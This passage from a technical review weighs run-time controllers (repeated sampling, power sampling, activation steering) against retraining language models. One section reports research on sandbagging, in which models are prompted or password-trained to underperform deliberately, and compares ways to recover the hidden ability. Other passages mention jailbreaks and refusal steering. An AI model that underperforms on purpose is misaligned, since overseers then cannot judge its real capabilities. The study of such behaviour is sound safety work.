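| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
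| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised the score by 3.2 points at k = 1 and lowered it by 4.4 points at k = 256, so a developer who stopped after 150 steps would have kept nearly all the coverage.

Even in these data, the original model doesn't always overtake the trained ones. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, every trained model scored slightly higher at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the original (96.2%). Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference in either direction.

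Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a hard American school math competition, the original 7-billion-weight model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a group of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the original had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model sets the limit for current reinforcement learning.

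This conclusion does not apply to all retraining. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above the original Qwen model at every number of samples (k) tested. DeepSeek-R1's outputs included solutions that the original model would rarely or never have sampled.

### Lucky guesses

When k is large, guessing also raises the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the correct answer at least once on about 64% of problems with 1,024 guesses per problem, and on about 23% with 256. A model's guesses are better than random, because it can often rule out most numbers without solving the problem.

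To check whether right answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME24 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they left out one unclear case. So guessing explains some successes but not the whole effect. The programming results support this, since code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. But the AIME24 check covers only a handful of problems, and a gap of a few problems at k = 1,024 is weak evidence unless somebody has read the solutions.

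### Newer models and longer training

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen3, a later family of models, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used 120 AIME problems from four years and drew 512 samples per problem from each original and trained model.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
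| Qwen3-8B, original | 19.8% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

By k = 256, the original models are ahead of the trained ones, but by too little to count as a clear crossing. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so these figures include lucky guesses. The models are also small by current standards. Only the companies that build the largest models can run this test on them, because it requires the original weights.

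Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions had a verified correct answer only before training than only after it, at the sample sizes they used. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the original model rarely answers correctly. During training, the model can settle on a wrong answer to such a problem before it has sampled a right one.

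The number of samples per problem during training affects how often this happens. If a right answer has a probability of 1%, training misses it 85% of the time with 16 samples and 0.6% of the time with 512. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already gone through about 3,000 steps of ProRL, an earlier method based on prolonged training. Further training with ProRL's 16 samples per problem brought no gain and eventually lowered mathematics scores, but with 512 samples the scores rose again. Liu and colleagues argue that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from too little exploration. Yue and colleagues saw a weaker sign of the same effect when they raised the number of samples from 8 to 32, although the original model still overtook the trained one.

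A higher average score doesn't show that the model now solves problems it could never have solved before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests for this more directly by tracking the problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts. It reports that some became solvable during training, but that losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

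This is evidence against a fixed limit, but chance could explain part of it. A problem with no success in 256 attempts may still have a success probability of 0.1%, and a second batch of 256 samples from the unchanged model would then solve it 23% of the time. Some problems would therefore seem to become solvable without any training, and resampling the original model on the same problems would measure how many. A second experiment in the same paper avoids this difficulty by comparing scores on whole benchmarks. When training used only the problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on both benchmarks, although training on easier problems could lower it.

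Coverage can rise without the model learning a new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes existing steps more reliable, which lets the model complete longer solutions. If training raises the success rate per step from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing a 20-step solution rises from about one in a million to 12%. A developer who needs the whole solution in one attempt would benefit greatly, even though the model could already perform each step some of the time.

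Outside help can also extend coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that finds problems near the limit of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because it uses a teacher's guidance, the result is closer to the fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs than to a test of reinforcement learning alone.

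### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a controller that needs no answer key or checker. It is based on the assumption that a complete answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it a high probability. The controller aims to draw each complete answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the original model's probability for that answer. Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best.

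Sharpening the distribution over whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 40% of the time and then always gives the same ending. It starts with B 60% of the time and then picks one of three equally likely endings, so each answer that starts with B has a probability of 20%. Sharpening only the first choice with α = 4 makes the model start with A 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers with the same α makes it start with A 84% of the time, because the answer that starts with A is the most probable one.

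Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate these probabilities by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program calculates how probable the old and new versions are under the original model. It accepts the new one with probability min(1, [p(new)⁴ · q(old)] / [p(old)⁴ · q(new)]), where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
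4. It repeats the rewriting ten times, then adds another block, until the answer is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for the rewriting step producing some versions more often than others. The rewriting can start in an earlier block, so the program can undo a mistake the model made near the beginning.

Karan and Du compared the method with a widely used form of reinforcement learning. They trained the same models with it on mathematics problems from the collection that MATH500 comes from. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and GPQA of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy for single answers.

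| Model and test | Original | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
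| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On mathematics, power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning for both Qwen models. Much of this came from the lower temperature, which recovered 67% of the gain for one model and 54% for the other without any rewriting. Without the low-temperature results, readers might have attributed all of power sampling's improvement to the rewriting.

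Power sampling's lead on programming is weaker evidence about retraining, because the training used only mathematics problems, and a developer who wanted better code would train on code. The largest lead, 59.8 points on HumanEval, also comes from a comparison with a poor training run, in which the Phi model gained almost nothing in mathematics and became worse at programming than the original.

Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. The multiplier is N · T / (4B), where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the length of a block. Because the multiplier grows with T, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at that length. Karan and Du point out that running the method on a set of problems takes about as much computation as one pass of training over a set of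 equal size, but the training is done only once.

Later methods reduce this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds several answers in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token, since rewriting elsewhere rarely changes the answer.

### Power sampling on harder problems

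Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's power sampling on newer models, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. Across three models, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some of the benefit of a lower temperature. That doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because power sampling in Karan and Du's experiment still recovered 61% and 70% of the remaining gain for the Qwen models when measured from their low-temperature scores.

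The sampler did not consistently improve results on AIME problems. Always picking the most likely token did about as well for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 problems and better in the other three comparisons, with a fraction of the computation. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text can have a high probability without being correct, which may be one reason the method works less well for long answers.

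A much simpler controller did better. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the retrained Qwen3-4B nearly always began with "Alright", so they forced the original model to do the same. Its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training, without extra computation. They could not have guessed this word in advance. A retrained model can therefore help a developer find a controller, even if the developer never deploys that model.

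They also ran both models together, letting the retrained model choose the next token only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. The original model wrote the rest. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Fixed rules that inserted other words typical of the retrained model did not recover the gain, and forcing "Wait" at certain places cut accuracy to 4.5%. The original model could continue well after the right choices, but none of the rules they tried could make those choices without the retrained model.

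### Automatic searches for better sampling rules

Researchers usually design sampling controllers by hand. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, automated the search for better ones:

1. They drew 128 answers to each problem from a frozen model and stored them. At every 500 tokens, they recorded the answer that the model would give if it stopped there.
2. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, wrote a controller that could start another answer, continue one, look at its interim result, drop it, or stop and return a final answer.
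3. They ran this controller on the stored answers, which required no new calls to the model.
4. The agent read the accuracy, the token count and a log of the controller's decisions, then wrote a better version. It had five rounds.

Each controller could have only one adjustable setting, which determined how many tokens it spent. Without this restriction, the agent wrote controllers that stopped too early, and average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%.

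The search used AIME problems from 2024. The table shows results on two later competitions, averaged over four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

| Controller | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 64 answers | 45.2% | 1,083,000 |
| Vote that stops once the answers agree enough | 45.2% | 507,000 |
| Discovered controller, lower budget | 45.3% | 331,000 |
| Discovered controller, higher budget | 47.1% | 622,000 |

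At the lower budget, the discovered controller matched the full vote's average accuracy with 69% fewer tokens. It used 35% fewer tokens than the vote that stops early, a simple rule that people had already designed. Results varied widely between models. At the lower budget, only Qwen3-1.7B was more accurate than with the full vote, by 4.3 points, and the other three models were slightly less accurate. The same model accounts for most of the average gain at the higher budget.

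Once the stored answers were available, the search cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. At that price, a developer can test many more controllers before deciding to retrain. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to decide when to stop sampling, while the language model stays frozen. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their controllers with a retrained model, so although their results show how to allocate samples, they don't establish whether sampling can replace training.

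### Abilities that a model withholds

The experiments so far tested whether an ability was present before training. In another type of experiment, the researchers know the ability is present because they have made the model hide it. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared methods that recover hidden abilities at run time with methods that train or alter weights.

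A prompt told four models to underperform, and four versions of Mistral had been trained to do so. The table gives the highest accuracy reached by any method of each type. The first four rows are results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Best run-time method | Best weight-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, prompted | 36.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 76.5% | 70.3% |
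| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 47.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral base, trained to need a password | 58.4% | 52.3% |
| Mistral instruct, trained to need a password | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral base, trained by a second method | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| Mistral instruct, trained by a second method | 28.1% | 39.2% |

Run-time methods and weight-level methods each did best in half of the rows. Run-time methods did best in three of the four cases where training had caused the failure, and weight-level methods in three of the four where a prompt had caused it, so the cause of a failure did not determine which type of fix worked better. Some of the gaps are small, and choosing the best method after seeing the results favours whichever type benefited more from chance. Ordinary fine-tuning was also unreliable. Qwen3-32B averaged 63.6% on MMLU after fine-tuning, with a spread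 of 19.3 points over five runs.

Llama's results show why claims of new ability need caution. The model could already answer many of these questions, but run-time methods recovered much less than training did, so someone who didn't know about the prompt might have concluded that training taught it the answers. Repeated sampling could also be misleading here. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer may not produce it even in many samples, and on a multiple-choice test a model that knows nothing will soon pick the right letter by chance.

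### When nothing can check the answer

Like coverage, pass@k assumes a perfect checker. In the invented example, the original model's 64 samples almost always include a right answer, but a sample picked at random is right only 10% of the time. Voting doesn't help if one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Zhang and colleagues report results for Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems. When the original model was sampled 16 times per problem, at least one answer was right for 30.0% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for 16.7%. The retrained model was right 19.3% of the time with a single answer and 25.8% with a vote among 16. Without a checker to pick out right answers, a vote among 16 answers from the original model was therefore less accurate than a single answer from the retrained model.

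A crossing therefore rules out one argument for retraining, that the original model cannot produce the right answer to those problems. It doesn't show that retraining is unnecessary, because necessity is defined in terms of failures in the answers the system returns. If a program can reliably test the answers and the budget allows k samples, the developer already has a controller and only needs to measure whether it meets the target. If no such program exists, the developer has to reach the target by voting, power sampling or another rule that works without an answer key. On the AIME problems, the rules that Zhang and colleagues tried fell well short of retraining, although another controller might still succeed.

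Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage over repeated sampling when users' questions have no answer key, because it needs a key only during training.

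## Experiments with activation steering against fine-tuning

Activation steering also works without an answer key at run time. It makes the unwanted output less likely by changing a frozen model's internal signals while the model writes, so no program has to pick out the right answer afterwards.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token. To build a steering signal, a developer runs the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as dialogues in which the booking assistant searches for the new date and dialogues in which it searches for the old one. The developer records the numbers at one layer, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, v. While the model answers a new request, a program changes that layer's output to

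h' = h + a · v,

where h is the layer's normal output for a token, a is a number that sets the strength, and h' is what the next layer receives. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and with a strength of 0.5 an output of (0, 4) becomes (1, 4). Real lists contain thousands of numbers. A negative strength pushes the model the other way. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), steering usually works best about halfway through the layers.

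Steering adds the same v to every dialogue, so v can't encode that this particular user wants Friday. At most it could strengthen a general tendency to use the latest value. Dokme and Heck's controller avoids this problem because it reads the internal signals without changing them, then edits the query to match.

### A controller that reaches inside the model

Steering leaves the weights fixed, but unlike prompting, it requires access to the model's internals, which usually means that operators must run the model on their own machines. Many methods also train the part they add. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering is a form of model adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting, and points out that few studies compare it with fine-tuning.

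Researchers disagree about which methods count as steering. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains small matrices that edit a model's internal signals. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a version called LoReFT among the steering methods, while *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) classes ReFT as fine-tuning. By the definition above, ReFT counts as retraining because it puts a trained module inside the model, while a fixed direction counts as a controller.

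When an inserted module fixes a failure, the fix shows that retraining was unnecessary only if the module counts as a controller rather than as retraining. Developers should therefore state what they trained, on which examples, and whether they can switch it off for a single request.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) compares steering with both prompting and fine-tuning, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. It covers sets of 500 concepts, such as terms related to apple trees, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which contain it. There are two tasks:

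- In concept detection, a method has to tell from the model's internal signals whether a text contains the concept.
- In steering, a method has to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

A second language model gives each steered answer 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

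3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that follows the instruction but only hints at the concept gets 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

Prompting steered best, followed by LoReFT, full fine-tuning and LoRA, the most common type of adapter. ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction, ranked below these, and the other steering methods ranked lower still. Full fine-tuning's rank is uncertain because it was tested only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts, and it might have done better with more training examples.

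Fine-tuning beat steering here, but prompting beat both. Since prompting also works from outside the model, the result does not support retraining. The task also differs from repairing a failure, because the models could already write about apple trees but nothing had called for it. Even so, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* measured prompting's score on the larger model at only 1.079 out of 2.

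### What later methods changed

Better directions closed part of the gap. Some of the weakest results on *AxBench* came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's signals into many features, each usable as a direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or produce it in the output, and only a few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that such features can outperform simple baselines. It chose among 20 strengths for each feature, which may have favoured steering because prompting has no strength to choose.

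Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed how steering interventions are trained in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They used pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, so that a positive steering strength favours the first and a negative strength favours the second. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, this narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it. When the task was to keep a concept out of the answers, the trained interventions withstood jailbreaks (messages designed to make a model ignore its instructions) that defeated prompting. Steering may therefore work better than prompting when users try to get around a fix.

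The steering strength can also vary within an answer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that a prompt changes a model's signals strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a small model to imitate this by choosing a strength for each token. Their method beat earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*.

Steering beats prompting on some kinds of target. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) did better than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models, though it lost to prompting on *AxBench*. It also beat every other steering method in all 12 of its comparisons.

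Yang and colleagues then tested 23 methods for side effects on the two Gemma-2 models. They used 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, none of which affects a score on *AxBench*. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. A version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. These results depend on how one combines the side effects into a single number, and a developer who cares about only one of them might rank the methods differently.

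### A trained shift that nearly matches full fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, came much closer to fine-tuning. They changed the output of every layer to

h' = h + W₂W₁h,

where W₁ is a trained matrix that compresses the layer's output to eight numbers and W₂ is another that expands them again. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on six sets of questions about reading, common sense, mathematics and nested lists. Average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the method trained only 0.04% as many weights. It also worked with reinforcement learning. On school mathematics problems, it raised a small model's accuracy from 10.2% to 84.3%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

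LoRA did better than the new method in some of the other tests. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points higher than full fine-tuning on average, while the new method scored 0.9 points lower.

Adila and colleagues call their method steering, but by the definition above it is an adapter, because it inserts trained matrices into every layer. Its success therefore shows that retraining can be small, but not that a controller would have been enough. The method trains fewer weights than fine-tuning but doesn't reduce the data needed, since it learns from the same kind of task examples.

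A version that used single vectors instead of matrices, which is closer to ordinary steering, did worse. It scored 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average on Gemma-3-1B, and 11.8 points below on Qwen3-4B on the nested lists, which require the model to carry out many operations in the right order. Adding the same vector every time may be too simple for such a task.

### Which weight changes steering can imitate

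Adila and colleagues explain these results by comparing what the two kinds of change do inside a layer. One part of each layer, the MLP, takes the incoming signal x, transforms it and adds the result back to x. The layer's output is

x + W · F(x),

where F(x) is the MLP's intermediate result and W is its last matrix of weights. The argument has three steps:

1. A small change to the MLP's earlier weights has an effect similar to that of a small change to x, so steering before the MLP can roughly imitate it.
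2. A change to W acts after F(x), so steering has to come after the MLP to imitate it.
3. The MLP contributes only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output, and the rest bypasses it. Steering after the addition can reach both parts.

But steering at that point can depend only on the sum. Suppose the signals are single numbers. In one case x is 3 and the MLP adds 1, and in another x is 1 and the MLP adds 3. Fine-tuning that doubles W changes the outputs to 5 and 7. Steering can't produce these different outputs, because the sum is 4 in both cases. It can double both sums to 8, which no change to W alone could do, because W doesn't affect x.

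In a real model, x and the MLP's contribution are high-dimensional vectors that usually point in different directions, so steering can partly separate them and the limit is not absolute. The reasoning also holds only for small changes, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge. It is consistent with their experiments, in which combining steering with fine-tuning beat either alone by up to 3.8% once a constraint forced the two to work in different directions.

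### A network that sets the strength for each request

A fixed strength treats a harmless request in the same way as a dangerous one. Weighted Activation Steering, which Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, designed to make models refuse harmful requests, uses a small separate network to set the strength each time:

1. The developers compute a direction v from the model's vocabulary by taking the average vector for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and subtracting the average for phrases such as "Sure".
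2. The small network reads the frozen model's signals at the end of the user's request. It outputs an overall strength s and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each layer.
3. While the model writes, a program adds s · w · α · v to each layer's output, where α is a fixed setting.

The network is trained to output s = 1 for harmful requests and s = 0 for harmless ones. The table compares each model without and with the controller. The first two columns give the share of requests the model refused, and the last two give accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and on completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag).

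| Model | Toxic requests refused | Jailbreaks refused | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% → 93.0% | 12.2% → 78.9% | 63.0% → 60.8% | 73.7% → 73.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 78.0% | 23.0% → 22.9% | 27.1% → 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0% → 95.0% | 14.0% → 81.7% | 57.1% → 54.2% | 69.8% → 65.4% |

The gains are large, and for Llama-3.1-8B the best competing steering method refused only 49.6% of the toxic requests. Hegazy and colleagues call the side effects minimal, which is accurate for the smallest model but less accurate for Mistral, which lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag. They present the method as an alternative to fine-tuning that needs less compute, but they did not test a fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from their results which works better.

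The refusal rates may also be too high. To identify refusals, the researchers first searched each answer for the phrases they had used to build v, and GPT-4o judged the less obvious cases. Steering makes those phrases more likely, and one of them, "I don't", also occurs in answers that comply. A scoring rule independent of the controller would give more reliable numbers.

On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the steered answers about half the time, so the controller did little visible harm. But these instructions resemble the harmless requests in the network's training data. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that the network may misjudge subtle requests.

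It is also unclear what the layer weights contribute. Replacing all of them with 0.5 cut refusals of toxic requests from 93.0% to 71.8%, which Hegazy and colleagues take as proof that the learned weights matter. But their training formula depends only on s, so it never adjusts the final connections that produce the layer weights. The average weight was 0.509, close to what untrained connections would give. Training the network again from several random starting points would show whether the 21-point difference is stable.

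### Too much strength and too specific a target

Hegazy and colleagues also varied the overall setting α on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers on ordinary instructions, with 50% meaning no difference.

| α | Toxic requests refused | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 42.1% |

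Raising α above 2 brings almost no further gain and makes ordinary answers steadily worse. Yang and colleagues found the same general pattern across steering methods, with side effects growing along with the intended effect. A developer who considers only failures when tuning the strength will tend to set it too high, so the tuning should also count the good answers that steering spoils.

Steering works much better for broad targets than for specific ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail on Gemma-2-9B. Steering with a simple difference of averages scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific. A direction trained with Wu and colleagues' method scored 2.94 and 1.72, while prompting stayed at around 3.0. This is discouraging for steering the booking assistant, because using the latest date the user gave is a very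 specific target.

The effect also depends on the input. Yang and colleagues built their interventions with English examples and tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the request, which a success rate that counted only the concept would not show.

### Models that return to the task while being steered

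Some models partly undo the steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models simple questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, for example, how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, with a stray reference to optics.

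Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer this way in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The count misses any recovery that isn't explicitly stated in the output. The largest model also differs from most of the others in design and training, so its size may not be the cause of its higher rate.

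Two further experiments help explain the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, and it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering, so reading its own off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. Reading its own text only partly explains how the model stays on topic afterwards. When the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length and kept steering, the continuation scored 30.4 out of 100, compared with 54.5 after a natural restart and 8.7 with no beginning supplied.

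A useful steering signal might meet the same resistance. If 3.8% of responses returned to the old behaviour, that alone would miss a 1% target. However, the study steered only toward irrelevant topics, and the model may have nothing to correct when the signal agrees with the user's request. Combining steering with a prompt that asks the model to check itself is a more immediate risk, because the prompt could undo some of the steering. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

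### Six measurements instead of one success rate

A single success rate at one steering strength doesn't show most of these problems. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six measurements and applies them to steering at up to eight places in small frozen models. The tasks include multiple-choice questions and refusal. The table gives one result for each measurement.

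| Measurement | Question | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does the chosen strength reach the target? | Refusal: never |
| Signed reversal | Does the opposite signal restore the old behaviour? | Refusal: never |
| Dose response | Does the effect grow steadily with strength? | Refusal: in all 48 tests |
| Feedback control | Can adjusting the strength hit several different targets? | Refusal: 12 to 22 of 40 targets, 10 of them already met without steering |
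| Off-target preservation | Do answers to unrelated prompts stay the same? | Multiple choice: not within the set limit in any run |
| Held-out reuse | Does the same intervention work on new inputs? | Multiple choice: about 2% of the intended change |

In the refusal results, stronger steering always moved the model further in the intended direction, but the model never reached the target. A trend like this can be mistaken for successful control if it is charted without the target.

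For a deployed fix, the most important test is whether it works on new questions. On new multiple-choice questions, Zhang recovered about 99% of the intended change by steering at the same places in the model and using the right answers to recalculate the steering strengths. With everything frozen, recovery fell to about 2%. Only the frozen result is relevant to deployment, where nobody has the right answers. The tests are small, with 24 questions per run in the main multiple-choice experiments, and larger models may behave differently.

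Hegazy and colleagues tested Weighted Activation Steering at several strengths, on unrelated tasks and on new collections of harmful requests, but they did not test reversal or feedback control. A developer does not need those two tests for most measured failures.

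## Experiments that change the course of training

Experiments with prompts, sampling and steering start from a finished model, so they can't show how its training produced a failure. To study that, researchers train two or more models of the same design and change one thing in training, such as the data, the stage at which the same data is used, or the reward rules. If the models' failure rates differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the change in training caused the difference.

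Judging whether retraining was necessary also requires an arm in which a controller runs on the original model, but few of these experiments include one.

### Grammar that a small model gets wrong

The BLiMP benchmark tests 67 grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. For example, "Only the guests who know Ana have ever complained" is correct, but "The guests who know only Ana have ever complained" is not, because "ever" needs an "only" that applies to the whole sentence.

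Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on 100 million tokens of web text. The model scored below 50% on nine patterns. For each of these, they replaced 1% of the web text with documents that contained the pattern and trained a new model from scratch. A larger language model wrote the documents, which included only about 3,000 sentences with the pattern. As a control, they trained another model with the same amount of synthetic text but without a target pattern. The table shows the share of pairs each model got right.

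| Pattern | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" with "only" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| "That" or a question word before a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| Early reflexives ("It was herself that Mary blamed") | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
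| Echo questions that split a noun phrase | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Questions about part of an "and" phrase | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| Reflexives with a misleading noun nearby | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight patterns improved by 11.8 to 48.5 points, but only six rose above 50%, two of them barely, and only four would meet a target of 60%. The untargeted text mostly made no difference or lowered the score, so the gains came from the examples of the pattern, not from synthetic text in general.

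Since the models differed only in 1% of their training text, the content of that text is a cause of the eight failures. The results also show that the model's design doesn't prevent it from learning these patterns. Renduchintala and Bhatia also attribute the failures to the rarity of the patterns in web text, which is plausible, but they did not count how often the patterns occur there. Training on a larger amount of ordinary text helped with some patterns but not others. With 100 times as much web text, the same type of model's score rose from 20.9% to 57.8% on "ever" with "only" but stayed at about 36% on early reflexives. Llama-3 70B, which trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored only 49.6% on early reflexives.

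About 30 sentences were enough to raise the score on early reflexives from 37.2% to 72.3%. For "ever" with "only", the score was 41.9% with the smallest amount of targeted text, 31.0% with ten times as much, and 69.4% with 100 times as much. The paper gives one score per condition, so the drop to 31.0% could be variation between training runs.

Renduchintala and Bhatia did not test a controller. A prompt with a few correct sentences might have shifted the model's preferences, and a separate grammar checker could have chosen between the two sentences. The study therefore shows that retraining is enough for some patterns and targets, but not whether it was necessary.

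### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

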